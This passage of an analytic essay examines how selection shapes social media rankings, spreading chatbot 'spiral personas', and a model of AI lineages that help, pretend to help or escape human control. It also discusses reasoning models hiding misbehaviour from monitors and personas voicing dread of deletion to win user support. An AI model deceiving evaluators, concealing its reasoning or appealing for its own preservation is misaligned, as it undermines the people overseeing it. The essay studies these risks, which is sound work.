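Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked one called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who stayed. Dislike of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was also 7.4 percentage points higher among those who switched. The effects seem to come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats hardly changed.

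Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two switches to what people did while the algorithm was on. Those who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7%, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed). A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so someone who later switches the algorithm off will keep seeing posts from accounts they found through it. This would also explain the null result at Meta, where users already had a ranked feed before the experiment removed it.

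The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't follow the same people through both switches. It turned the algorithm off for long-standing users of the ranked feed and on for people who had earlier chosen to avoid it. The second group was older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the asymmetry remained, but they can't rule out other differences, such as a stronger desire for control. Facebook and X also differ in their content and owners, which may be enough to explain the Meta result.

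Another experiment on X shows that reordering feeds can also affect polarization. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down in people's feeds. Gauthier and colleagues report that this affected how people felt about the other party, while switching X's own ranking on or off did not. Perhaps a change aimed at one kind of post has more effect than a ranking that changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out.

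The evidence from YouTube mostly goes against the popular fear that recommendations lead ordinary viewers step by step to extreme videos. Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This suggests that many of these viewers already wanted such videos, and that the algorithm isn't responsible for every unpleasant habit.

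### What experiments on individuals can't detect

All these experiments changed what some people saw while everybody else kept posting as before. They therefore provide little evidence about whether rankings have changed what creators make, which is the part of the process that most resembles evolution.

Suppose 10% of posts were angry before a platform introduced its ranking. Creators then copied whatever did well, until 30% of posts were angry. The ranking also moves angry posts up, so they make up 40% of a ranked feed. Researchers who switch some users to a chronological feed will find 40% in one group and 30% in the other, and report an effect of 10 percentage points. The full effect of the ranking is 30 points, but the comparison misses 20 of them because both feeds contain the extra angry posts that creators now write. If the platform then stopped favouring angry posts and creators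 kept writing them out of habit, researchers who repeated the experiment would find no effect.

A larger sample of readers would estimate the 10 points more precisely but still miss the other 20, because creators have no reason to change their style when a few thousand of their readers join a study. Milli and colleagues make this point about both their own results and those of Guess and colleagues, and suggest that long-term effects on content could be larger than the ones they measured.

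A second reason chronological feeds are a poor guide to what people would see without an algorithm is that the algorithm influences whom they follow. Gauthier and colleagues measured this after the experiment by comparing the chronological feeds of people who had switched the ranking on with those of people who had not. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher in the first group's feeds.

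To detect a change in supply, researchers would have to vary what creators experience. They could change the ranking for an entire language community or country and compare posts there with posts elsewhere. Or they could give some creators more attention for one kind of post and see whether their later posts change. Even then, a change could come from creators imitating successful rivals or from each creator's own trial and error, and only imitation is selection among variants in the sense of the Price equation. Platforms can run such experiments much more easily than outsiders, but they may not want to publish the results.

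### Who can still change the ranking

Twitter's ranking passes the first of the three tests for loss of control because it produced a trait that nobody seems to have aimed at. The company optimised for engagement, and the ranking showed users angrier political tweets, which they said they didn't want. Even specialists failed to predict some of this. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave people less angry, reasonably assuming that companies keep the algorithms that bring users back and that people come back to what makes them happy. The conservative tilt that Gauthier and colleagues found is harder to classify. They point out that such effects may depend on the owner's preferences, but an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

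A platform can reverse this kind of selection, because it can change its ranking at any time. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls Twitter the first major platform to publish its formula, which it did in 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a reply then counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, but by August 2026 it was worth ten. The comparison is rough, because the effect of a weight also depends on the probabilities that the model predicts. Still, the company has clearly changed what it selects for more than once.

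A platform that stops ranking by engagement does lose some use. Among the people in Gauthier and colleagues' study who had started on the chronological feed, 23% of those who stayed on it cut down their use of X, against 18% of those who switched to the ranked one. A rival with a more engaging feed could gain some of that time. But the difference is modest, and far too small to put a cautious platform out of business within a year. Companies may therefore be able to change their rankings more than they do.

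Changing the ranking may not undo its past effects, though. Users keep the accounts they followed, and creators presumably keep some of the habits they learned. Leaving the platform seems to do more. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The participants left while their friends stayed, so the experiments can't show what would happen if a large part of a platform's users left together and took much of its content with them.

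One platform's ranking doesn't reach all of society, but half of American adults get news from social media at least sometimes, and a quarter call it their main source. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, but only 11% in the ranked ones. Opinions shifted slightly, including on whether prosecutors should investigate a politician, though party loyalty did not change. A feed can therefore affect public support for some of the institutions that people would use to correct it.

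## Content that spreads through chatbots and their users

Unlike a recommender system, which chooses among existing posts, a chatbot rewrites what its user gives it, and the user can post the result where other people and other models will read it. People and models can then both spread the text, and either can change it before passing it on.

### What language models do to a story

Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield (2023) studied the machine half of this loop in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They had ChatGPT summarise a story, then summarise its own summary, and so on, using stories from earlier experiments on people. Like the people in those experiments, ChatGPT was most likely to keep details that were negative, threatening or social, that fitted gender stereotypes, or that defied ordinary biology.

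This counts as selection if the variants are the story's details, because some were copied and others were not. If the variant is the whole story, there was no selection, as in any transmission chain. Outside the laboratory, both details and whole stories could be selected, since a model may keep the frightening details of whatever it summarises and people may then share the most frightening summaries.

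In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tracked properties such as toxicity and length as texts passed along chains of several models. The texts drifted towards attractors, in Sperber's sense. The drift was stronger when the instructions were loose than when the model only had to rephrase, and stronger for toxicity than for length. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues translated texts repeatedly and found that errors accumulated, though stricter prompts reduced them. In late 2025, Hintze and colleagues reported that when they alternated a program that draws pictures with one that describes them, the chains ended in about a dozen stock scenes, such as lighthouses in storms.

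These later chains had no competition either, so alteration alone can explain the convergence. The chains also left out the people who decide what to paste into a chatbot and what to post afterwards.

### Sydney

In February 2023, people spread the output of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney. In a long conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose published the transcript, other users posted alarming exchanges of their own, and within days Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

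The articles and posts stayed online, where developers collect training data, and later models could describe Sydney and imitate it. In 2024 Roose reported that Meta's Llama 3, which had no connection to Bing, had ended a rant about him with "I hate Kevin Roose".

People published the disturbing conversations and ignored the dull ones, so selection was strong at that point in the loop. The evidence for the rest of the loop is weaker. A model that imitates Sydney on request has learned about a famous character, as it has learned about Hamlet. The rant is more suggestive, but it is one anecdote, and nobody has shown that text from these later models produced another generation of models that behave like Sydney.

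### The spiral personas

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) described a larger case from two years later, in which users believed that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a character with its own name. There were a few such reports early in 2025 and many more from the start of April. The characters' writing kept returning to spirals, recursion and consciousness, so Lopez called them spiral personas. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a Reddit post that ends with the persona, Nexis, saying that it, not the account's owner, wrote the post.

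These personas spread through several kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to call up a persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time. A "spore" is a longer file describing one persona, so that a user can revive the persona in a new conversation or on another company's model. Users also founded subreddits and Discord servers to share these texts. They posted manifestos too, many with the stated aim of getting into future models' training data. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, an encoding that few people can read unaided. Lopez decoded it and found, among other things, a commitment to non-violence.

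Lopez gathered the cases by hand, looking through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. This was a good way to discover the phenomenon, but it can't show how common it is, because it misses people who talk to a persona and never post about it. Lopez also lists drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much they predict.

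The press has since given a figure of about 10,000 for 2025. *Spiralism* (Jacobs, 2026) calls it Lopez's estimate of the number of accounts, while *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Lopez recorded that many cases. Lopez's essay puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, which would mean one case per 19,000 users. This ratio means little, because the 10,000 leaves out private users and may include people who were only playing along.

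*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers complete conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, 391,562 messages in total. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Many participants came from a support group, so these rates describe conversations that went badly rather than ordinary use.

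### A friendly persona in a harmful pattern

Lopez called the personas parasitic when they harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas (2026), one of Kulveit's co-authors on gradual disempowerment, asks what would follow if the comparison with parasites were taken seriously. Douglas argues that the thing that replicates is a pattern of information, which can live in people, models and text, and that the persona is more like a symptom the pattern causes in a model.

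A persona's character is a poor guide to the harm its pattern does. For example, a persona might comfort a lonely man and ask only that others get to know it too. He might then stay up every night posting its seed prompt and eventually lose his job. Even if every message was kind, and as sincere as a chatbot's messages can be, the pattern would still have harmed him and reached new people through him.

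Douglas adds that screening for deception might not help, because it would leave personas with honest intentions that happen to spread well. Expressions of distress could spread for the same reason. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind most of Lopez's cases. Users protested, and according to Fortune (2026) the company agreed within days to keep it for paying customers. A persona that says it dreads deletion gives its user a reason to join such a protest, whether or not it feels anything. Douglas concludes that apparent good intentions are no reason to drop precautions, but not that people may ignore what personas say about their own welfare.

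### How harm should depend on the route

Virulence is the harm that a spreading variant does to its host. Biologists expect it to depend on how a parasite spreads from host to host, since a parasite gains by taking more from its host but loses if the host dies before passing it on. Douglas applies this reasoning to four routes of transmission.

| Route | What the pattern needs from its user | Predicted harm to users |
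|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship with a persona | Months of continued conversation | Low, perhaps even a benefit |
| Posting seeds and manifestos for other people | Enough health to keep posting | Higher |
| Text that enters a later model's training data | A single upload | Highest of the routes that use people |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | Unclear, since harm to people no longer limits the spread |

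An example with invented numbers illustrates the second row. Suppose each posted seed has a 1% chance of recruiting a new user. A mild pattern leads its user to post once a week for 100 weeks, which recruits one person on average. A severe pattern leads its user to post 30 times a week but puts them in hospital after six weeks. It still spreads better, recruiting 1.8 people on average. If moderators ban any account at its fifth post in a week, the severe pattern recruits only 0.05 people and the mild one is unaffected. According to Lopez, moderators of ordinary subreddits did stop these posts quickly, but users often responded by starting their own subreddits.

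The first row fits the biology less well, because a private relationship keeps a pattern going without spreading it to anyone new. Selection applies here only because it also acts on which patterns people keep.

When content spreads through training data, each generation lasts from one model to the next, which leaves little time for selection. A small community might still affect a model. Douglas points to research on data poisoning, which found that the amount of text needed to corrupt a model did not grow with the size of its training set. But people designed that text to corrupt a model, and most manifestos are probably less effective.

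The prediction for the last two routes also needs qualifying, because removing a penalty for harm doesn't reward harm. Douglas is concerned about messages between AI systems because many of the worst human pandemics came from germs that had evolved in animals, without depending on people.

The one large trial of that route has been Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 with a notice that humans could watch but not take part. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) reports that it had 1.5 million accounts within four days and that agents there seemed to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism. The accounts had produced about 62,000 posts and 2.3 million comments, so at most about 4% of them had started a post. The religion shows that agents will elaborate on each other's text. It is much weaker evidence of evolution, since people had set the agents up and could tell them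 what to write.

### The predictions in December 2026

Douglas dated some of these predictions, so they can be checked. The most testable was that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to one route and one kind of user. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, with the same dynamics, imagery and target population, that would be evidence against strong selection.

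There is more variety now. Pollak's *Spiralware* surveys dozens of products for spiritual transformation, including apps that speak as the customer's higher self, imitations of famous gurus, and companions for people taking psychedelics. But people designed these products with particular customers in mind. One of the first was The Architect, a chatbot that the entrepreneur Robert Edward Grant announced to about 700,000 Instagram followers in early 2025. It began as a free version of ChatGPT, moved to Grant's own platform and then became a paid feature of a streaming service. Douglas had written that personas using several routes at once would count against the parasite comparison, and The Architect uses many.

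Douglas also expected features that help a pattern spread to become standard, and decoration such as spirals to drift or disappear. The first prediction looks right for the commercial products, which Pollak finds have settled on named guides, long-term memory and long, expansive answers, apparently without much coordination. But spirals have persisted. Jacobs was still describing them in August 2026, along with recursion and resonance, though articles like this largely retell the cases of 2025. Douglas had allowed that the spiral might turn out to be useful to the pattern.

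A third prediction was that if companies suppressed the personas, subtler ones would replace them within months. The biggest countermeasure, whether or not OpenAI intended it as one, was the final retirement of GPT-4o on 13 February, according to AI Coachella Valley's *GPT-4o Retires on Valentine’s Eve* (2026). No wave of disguised personas on other models has come to light since, and one commenter on Douglas's essay thinks that new cases at scale ended with GPT-4o. Well-disguised personas would be hard to notice, so this prediction is easier to confirm than to refute.

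Douglas tentatively expected harm to split into very mild and very severe cases, with fewer in between. Nobody can check this yet. Pollak suspects many of these experiences are harmless or valuable, but writes that nobody has a systematic picture of them.

On balance, the uniformity test counts against strong selection. The core of the phenomenon has kept its themes, and most of the new variety comes from entrepreneurs. Douglas had warned that a small phenomenon might go through too few generations for strains to separate. But if a generation takes two weeks, about twenty passed between February and December. The invented health scares needed half as many to crowd out most other posts.

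The evidence is still weak, partly because of how people recognise cases. Lopez treats alchemical triangles as a good sign of a spiral persona. Observers might never count a strain that had dropped the triangles and spirals and talked about getting rich instead. Those who search for the old symbols will tend to find that the symbols have lasted.

### Agents, training or evolution

Lopez thinks the persona is the agent and the language model is mostly the material it runs on. A persona can move from one company's model to another's, often at its own suggestion, and people with very different interests end up posting about the same subjects. Dyads also designed and tested seeds, which involves choosing actions for their results. Even so, Lopez thinks the parasitism was most likely mainly an accident, produced through personas that were not themselves malicious.

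Nyx (2026), in *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, replies that this understates the model's role. Other models could sustain a spiral persona, but GPT-4o started the great majority of them, so its training must have made such characters unusually easy to call up. Nyx also doubts that agreement between personas is evidence of anything inside them. Many personas used the word "ache" for the lack of continuity between conversations, which Lopez took as a possible sign of experience. But these models were trained on much of the same text, and newer ones were also trained on text about spiral personas.

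A simpler explanation involves neither an agent nor much evolution. The same commenter who thought the cases ended with GPT-4o argues that training for approval teaches a model to produce vaguely spiritual text whenever a conversation leans that way, because some users love it. Anthropic's figures, quoted by Simon Willison, fit this. When people asked Claude for guidance, it was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, but less often on other topics. The psychiatrist Joe Pierre, whom Jacobs cites, sees a modern form of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute human qualities to a computer that converses like a person. On this account, the user and the model lead each other away from reality without needing text from anyone else.

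The timing supports this account. The boom followed an update to GPT-4o on 27 March 2025, at about the time ChatGPT gained a memory of past conversations, and it cooled in August when OpenAI first withdrew the model. Lopez also reports that users were upset to find their private revelations in other people's posts and suspected theft. If the same ideas arose separately in each conversation, that is attraction, as in the transmission chains. Claude models left to talk to each other drift towards similar mystical themes without any seeds.

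Training does not explain everything, because a pasted prompt, or seed, can produce a spiral persona in a model that rarely starts one. When that happens, something has passed from one conversation to another. A commenter on Lopez's essay argued that the users who post such prompts are misguided altruists who sincerely believe they are helping a trapped mind. That is probably true of many, but it doesn't rule out selection. If claims of suffering move people, they will make more copies of texts that contain such claims, whether or not the claims are true.

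Evidence for the rest of Lewontin's conditions is missing. Nobody has shown that different seeds produce lastingly different personas, or that some kinds leave more descendants than others because of what they contain. Researchers could test this by adapting the method of *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), in which one language model plays a user who opens with a conspiracy theory, a grandiose delusion or something similar, and then talks to ChatGPT for 20 turns. They could start from several different seeds, end each conversation with a seed for the next one, and let simulated users choose which seeds to pass on. A second version with random choices would show how much of the result came from selection, as the neutral condition did in Pilgrim and colleagues' market.

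### Who could stop it

The spiral personas meet the first of the three tests, at least in their original form. OpenAI did not set out to build a chatbot that talks like a mystic and recruits its users. The trait may come more from training than from selection between texts, but training for approval is also a form of selection, because it keeps whatever scores well.

On the second test, OpenAI could switch off GPT-4o, the model that started most cases, and eventually did. It took two attempts because the people most attached to the model objected. The company can't recall the seeds and spores, which anyone can use with an open model. A seed that works half the time will keep producing personas for anyone who wants one, though few people may want one unless a model offers it unprompted.

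The personas fall far short of the third test. Brinsa (2026) notes in *A Religion With No Church* that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement, and some seemed to be writing more for future training data than for human readers. Training data is also the only route by which such a small group could reach nearly everyone who uses a chatbot. That route runs through a handful of companies, which choose what their models learn from and can test a model before they release it.

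## Whether dependence on humans keeps selection in check

AI companies can interrupt the spread of a chatbot persona because the persona needs a model to run on, and models need people to build, power and repair them. Much of the dispute about selection depends on whether being needed in this way protects people. In a passage that Lo and Zhao quote, Butler supposed in 1863 that machines would "treat us kindly" because they could not exist without us. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human needs because they could not run without people. On this view, selection favours human interests while AI and institutions need humans, and may stop favouring them when that need ends.

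Lo and Zhao's model only partly supports the idea that dependence on humans keeps selection in check. In the model, AI may gain nothing by helping humans even when it needs them, and it may keep helping them when it could manage without them if they give it enough in return.

### How helping humans can spread

The individuals in the model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. Instances with the same weights, infrastructure and habits form a lineage, such as a model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes about three months to a year. During that time, an instance earns money and attention that make new instances possible. It can put everything into new instances, or create fewer and provide a service to humans, such as public health work.

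A lineage that helps humans therefore ends up with fewer copies than it otherwise would. Its help may leave humanity larger or richer and better able to support AI, but that support reaches every lineage, including those that never help. Only the lineage that helps gives up copies, so it loses ground unless humans treat it better than its rivals.

The instances of a lineage share weights and hardware, so one fault can disable all of them. Humans then restore some and try to pick the helpful ones. Helping therefore slows a lineage's growth slightly in ordinary generations but improves its chances of recovering after a failure. No instance has to know this or reason about humans. Lineages differ in how often their instances help, and some grow faster than others.

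Suppose a share $f$ of a lineage's instances help. If repairs are all that humans offer, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

$$I(f) = p\,\log\big[(1-s)h_H + h_A + f(2s-1)h_H\big] + (1-p)\,\log\big[m(1-cf)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a shared failure in any generation. Without a failure, an instance that doesn't help produces $m$ instances for the next generation, and helping lowers that number by a fraction $c$. After a failure, humans restore a helpful instance with probability $s$ and an unhelpful one with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures how accurately they choose. Each restoration adds $h_H$ instances to the next generation. The lineage's own repair systems add $h_A$ for every instance, helpful or not. The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds, so a single disaster can cancel the gains of many good generations.

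In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, failures occur in 5% of generations, an instance that helps makes 10% fewer copies, humans choose perfectly, and AI can't repair itself. The table compares four lineages of equal starting size under these conditions, with $m=2$ and $h_H=1$. The last column gives each lineage's size after 100 generations, five of them with failures, relative to the lineage in which half the instances help.

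| Share of instances that help | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a failure | Relative size after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 2.00 | × 0 | 0 |
| 10% | × 1.98 | × 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 50% | × 1.90 | × 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | × 1.80 | × 1 | 0.19 |

A lineage grows fastest when exactly half its instances help. If none help, it has the most offspring on average, 1.9 per instance per generation, but the first failure destroys it. If all help, it gets through every failure intact but gives up more offspring for that protection than it needs to.

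### When helpfulness disappears

The share of helpful instances that selection favours is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-s) + h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The formula applies when humans choose better than a coin toss.

If humans make mistakes, some unhelpful instances get repaired anyway. In the example, 90% accuracy lowers the favoured share from 50% to 38%, and at about 74% accuracy the share reaches zero. People may find it hard to be this accurate. For example, the users whose protests brought back GPT-4o were attached to it, but it may not have been the model that had helped people most.

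Self-repair has a similar effect, because a lineage that can recover alone has less need for insurance. In the example, even if humans choose perfectly, helpfulness disappears once AI can repair itself about 53% as well as humans can. If failures occur in only 2% of generations, that threshold falls to 20%.

Lo and Zhao describe two ways AI could cross this limit. First, a lineage might put resources into its own repair systems. In the example, each unit of resources spent on helping brings ten units of human repair, so selection eliminates helping once a unit spent on self-repair yields more than ten. Second, the AI population might outgrow its repairers. If a fixed number of engineers look after more and more instances, each instance gets less repair, and its own abilities matter more even if they haven't improved. A software patch that fixes every copy at once would avoid this dilution.

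More reliable AI could therefore be worse for people, because a lineage gains less from human goodwill when failures are rarer. Lo and Zhao apply the same reasoning to humans, for whom the ability to manage without AI is a disadvantage in normal times and useful only when AI fails. As failures become rarer, selection leaves fewer people with that ability, and people lose some of their power to restrict AI.

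### Who does the checking

Choosing which systems to restore takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result. Lo and Zhao model two inherited types of people, those who check an AI system before helping it and those who don't. If both types benefit equally, the checkers have fewer descendants because only they make the effort. They eventually disappear, and helpful AI then disappears too. If checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people already do it to make AI more helpful.

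Free riding is a real problem, but inheritance is a strange way to model it. People can learn from others to check, as they learned to want small families, and they can pay inspectors out of taxes without waiting for a gene or a family tradition to spread. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real responses depend on institutions and collective decisions. Free riding between countries may be a closer match, since a government that pays to test AI systems also protects countries that pay nothing.

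### Some help may not be enough

Selection can favour some helpfulness and still leave too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that unhelpful activity lowers it, and that both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant. If AI's influence can grow without limit, and unhelpful activity does half as much harm per unit as helpful activity does good, humans need at least a third of AI activity to be helpful.

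In the earlier example, keeping any activity helpful requires 74% accuracy, and keeping a third of it helpful requires 87%. At 90% accuracy, 38% of activity is helpful, which is more than the third needed. If AI can repair itself a tenth as well as humans can, the helpful share drops to 26%. The AI population can then grow without human help, and in the model the human population eventually shrinks towards zero.

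AI that can't repair itself at all is much safer. As it harms people, fewer are left to repair it, so each failure reduces its numbers more and people recover. Lo and Zhao prove that such AI can't drive humans to extinction if its effect on human growth has a limit. The proof doesn't cover a catastrophe that kills everyone at once.

When AI can repair itself, luck may decide the outcome. In one set of simulations, a growing human population could provide more repair, which made AI more helpful, but a growing AI population did more harm in the meantime. Humans won this race within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs that started from identical conditions. AI suffered five shared failures during the first human generation of one run that humans won, but only one in a run that they lost.

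### Penalties and what happens after them

People can also restrict AI directly, by refusing to deploy or fund systems that seem unhelpful. In this part of the model, an AI lineage can then remain restricted, become helpful, seem helpful without being so, or spread through channels that people don't control.

In Lo and Zhao's example, helping reduces a lineage's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15% and escaping by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one system in ten, but pretenders always fool them. A penalty that removes 10% of growth is too weak, because lineages that ignore it grow faster than those that help. With a 30% penalty, helpful lineages keep 87.3% of their growth and pretenders keep 85%, so helpful lineages outgrow pretenders. With a 90% penalty, each mistaken punishment does more damage, and helpful lineages keep only 81.9% of their growth. Pretenders still keep 85%, so they take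 over.

The problem arises when harsh penalties are combined with frequent mistakes. With the same costs but an error rate of 5% instead of 10%, helping beats pretending at every level of penalty. The result also depends on pretenders never getting caught, which is pessimistic, and on pretending costing more than helping. If pretending cost less, no penalty could make helping the better strategy.

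Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues as a sign that the danger is real. Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models began to hide it. The hiding arose during the training of individual models, whereas Lo and Zhao's result requires only that some lineages already pretend and that people then copy those lineages more.

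If restrictions end, their effects can fade. Suppose helping reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, failures are rare, and humans repair systems regardless of how they behave. After 50 AI generations, or about one human generation, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to one that never helps falls to about 8% of its starting value.

The decline is much slower if humans still try to repair the helpful systems. In three simulated cases, the helpful share averaged at least 87% over the first 50 AI generations after restrictions ended. It took 600 to 2,200 generations to fall close to its long-run level of between 20% and 48%, or 300 to 1,100 years if a generation lasts six months. A check soon after restrictions ended would therefore look reassuring even if the long-run share were too low for human survival, but people would have centuries to notice the trend and respond.

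### How far to trust the model

The insurance argument depends on failures that would destroy an entire lineage unless someone restored it. Nobody has a record of how often such failures happen, so the most important number in the model is unknown.

It also requires the instances of a lineage to behave independently, so that some help while others don't. Copies of one model may well act alike, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated. If all instances make the same choice in each generation, selection generally favours either complete helpfulness or none. In the example with perfect accuracy, self-repair then rules out helpfulness at about 16% of human capacity, rather than 53%.

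Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values from illustrative ranges, assuming no self-repair. Selection favoured enough helpfulness for human survival in only 2.4% of them. When they made the assumptions about failures, accuracy, costs and harm all more favourable, the share rose to 99.7%. Neither figure is a forecast, since nobody knows which values are realistic.

The most optimistic change lets people reward AI in ordinary times as well as repair it. If humans reward the systems they judge helpful with enough money or hardware to produce 20% more copies, the 2.4% becomes 36.4%. A large enough reward makes full helpfulness the best strategy no matter how well AI can repair itself. If humans judge helpfulness with 90% accuracy and helping reduces a system's copies by 10%, a reward of 12.5% more copies is enough.

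This changes the question from whether AI needs humans to whether humans have anything worth offering, which is close to Davidson's point about owners and buyers. But the reward has to grow with what AI earns by itself. People would struggle to fund a 12.5% bonus if they received only 4% of the world's income, unless they could also tax the rest.

### Governments that live on oil

The model can't show how much being needed has protected people in practice. Oil-rich countries provide a partial test of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because a government funded by oil sales depends less on its citizens' work, as would one funded by taxes on AI profits.

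Political scientists usually theorize that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and spend heavily on public services and favours, so fewer people demand a say in government. Citizens may live well under such a government and still have little influence over it. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reports that countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic between 1960 and 1979, but after 1979 those without it were almost three times as likely to do so. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined the results of earlier studies, 29 by Ross's count, and found that oil was associated with less democracy overall, but that the relationship varied a good deal between regions and between countries with different institutions.

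The best-known challenge is Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that lasting differences between countries, such as a long history of weak institutions, could explain both reliance on oil and the lack of democracy. They therefore followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no systematic tendency for resources to hold democracy back. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they classed 45 as unharmed or better off politically.

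Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They found no clear effect of oil on democracy before the 1970s and a strong one from about 1980. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. Andersen and Ross add that one can't judge the effect of oil by looking only at countries that have it, because many of them became somewhat more democratic while countries without oil moved much further toward democracy.

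This reply is convincing about the period since 1980, and it makes the comparison with AI more precise. The effect seems to depend on whether the government receives the money. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, used better data on public finances and also attributed the effect to government revenue rather than resource income in general. AI companies that earned enormous profits but paid little tax would therefore be a poor match for a modern oil state.

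If oil money weakens democracy, losing it should strengthen democracy. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After fifteen years, the countries' democracy scores had risen by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the general trend among them. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, and protests for democracy increased. Other events might have coincided with the peaks, though Andersen and colleagues think this unlikely. The countries also remained much less democratic than those without oil.

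There is weaker evidence that taxes themselves make people hold governments to account. Ross describes an experiment by Laura Paler in which 1,863 villagers in Indonesia monitored officials more when led to think of public money as taxes, but not when it was presented as a windfall. Larger experiments in Ghana and Uganda found no such difference. *Taxation without Representation?* (2017) reports that roughly half the participants were willing to sign petitions and donate money to scrutinise government spending, whether the funds came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. The published version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, suggests that people there may hardly notice taxes included in prices, and that they feel all public money belongs to them. If so, citizens might also demand a say over revenue from AI. These experiments did not test whether a government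 that didn't need their taxes would listen.

Institutions also seem to make a difference. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) examined roughly 950 Brazilian municipalities, where a fixed formula shares out offshore oil royalties and local politicians can't influence the amount. The money helped mayors win re-election, particularly where institutions were weak. Mayors there hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) finds that oil has not transformed politics in Guyana as the theory predicts, and blames the country's political troubles on older ethnic divisions and winner-take-all elections.

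The evidence that oil has kept autocracies from becoming democratic is stronger than the evidence that it has turned democracies into autocracies, which Ross finds mixed. Established democracies might therefore keep representing their citizens for some time after AI began to supply most of the government's revenue. But oil states still need human soldiers, officials and engineers. A state that replaced these workers with AI would depend on its people even less, so the record of oil states may understate the danger to ordinary citizens.

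It offers much less support for the fear that everyone, including rulers, will lose control. In oil-rich autocracies, a few people still hold power. The usual explanation also doesn't involve selection between states, since a ruler can use oil money to stay in office whether or not rival countries do the same.

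## Interventions that change what gets selected

When a dangerous trait belongs to one AI system, people can retrain that system or switch it off. But if selection produced the trait, another system with the same trait will probably take its place, because selection still favors it. In Alexander's lake, closing one polluting farm does little good while every other farm can save $300 a month by disconnecting its filter.

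Corrections on social media have a similar limit. A correction can reduce the spread of one post, but its author keeps the same followers and the same reasons to write another. In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes, and X displays those that score well. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, cite research in which posts with a displayed note got fewer reposts. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts received a displayed note with users whose posts received only a proposed one, and found no detectable reduction in the corrected users' later misleading posts.

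Removing a variant can work when replacements are rare. New spiral personas may have largely stopped appearing once OpenAI retired GPT-4o, perhaps because few other models produced them unprompted. Where replacements are common, people have to change the selection process itself, by changing which variants do well, what can copy them, how hard their makers compete, or how much control people keep over the results.

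### Ranking by what people value

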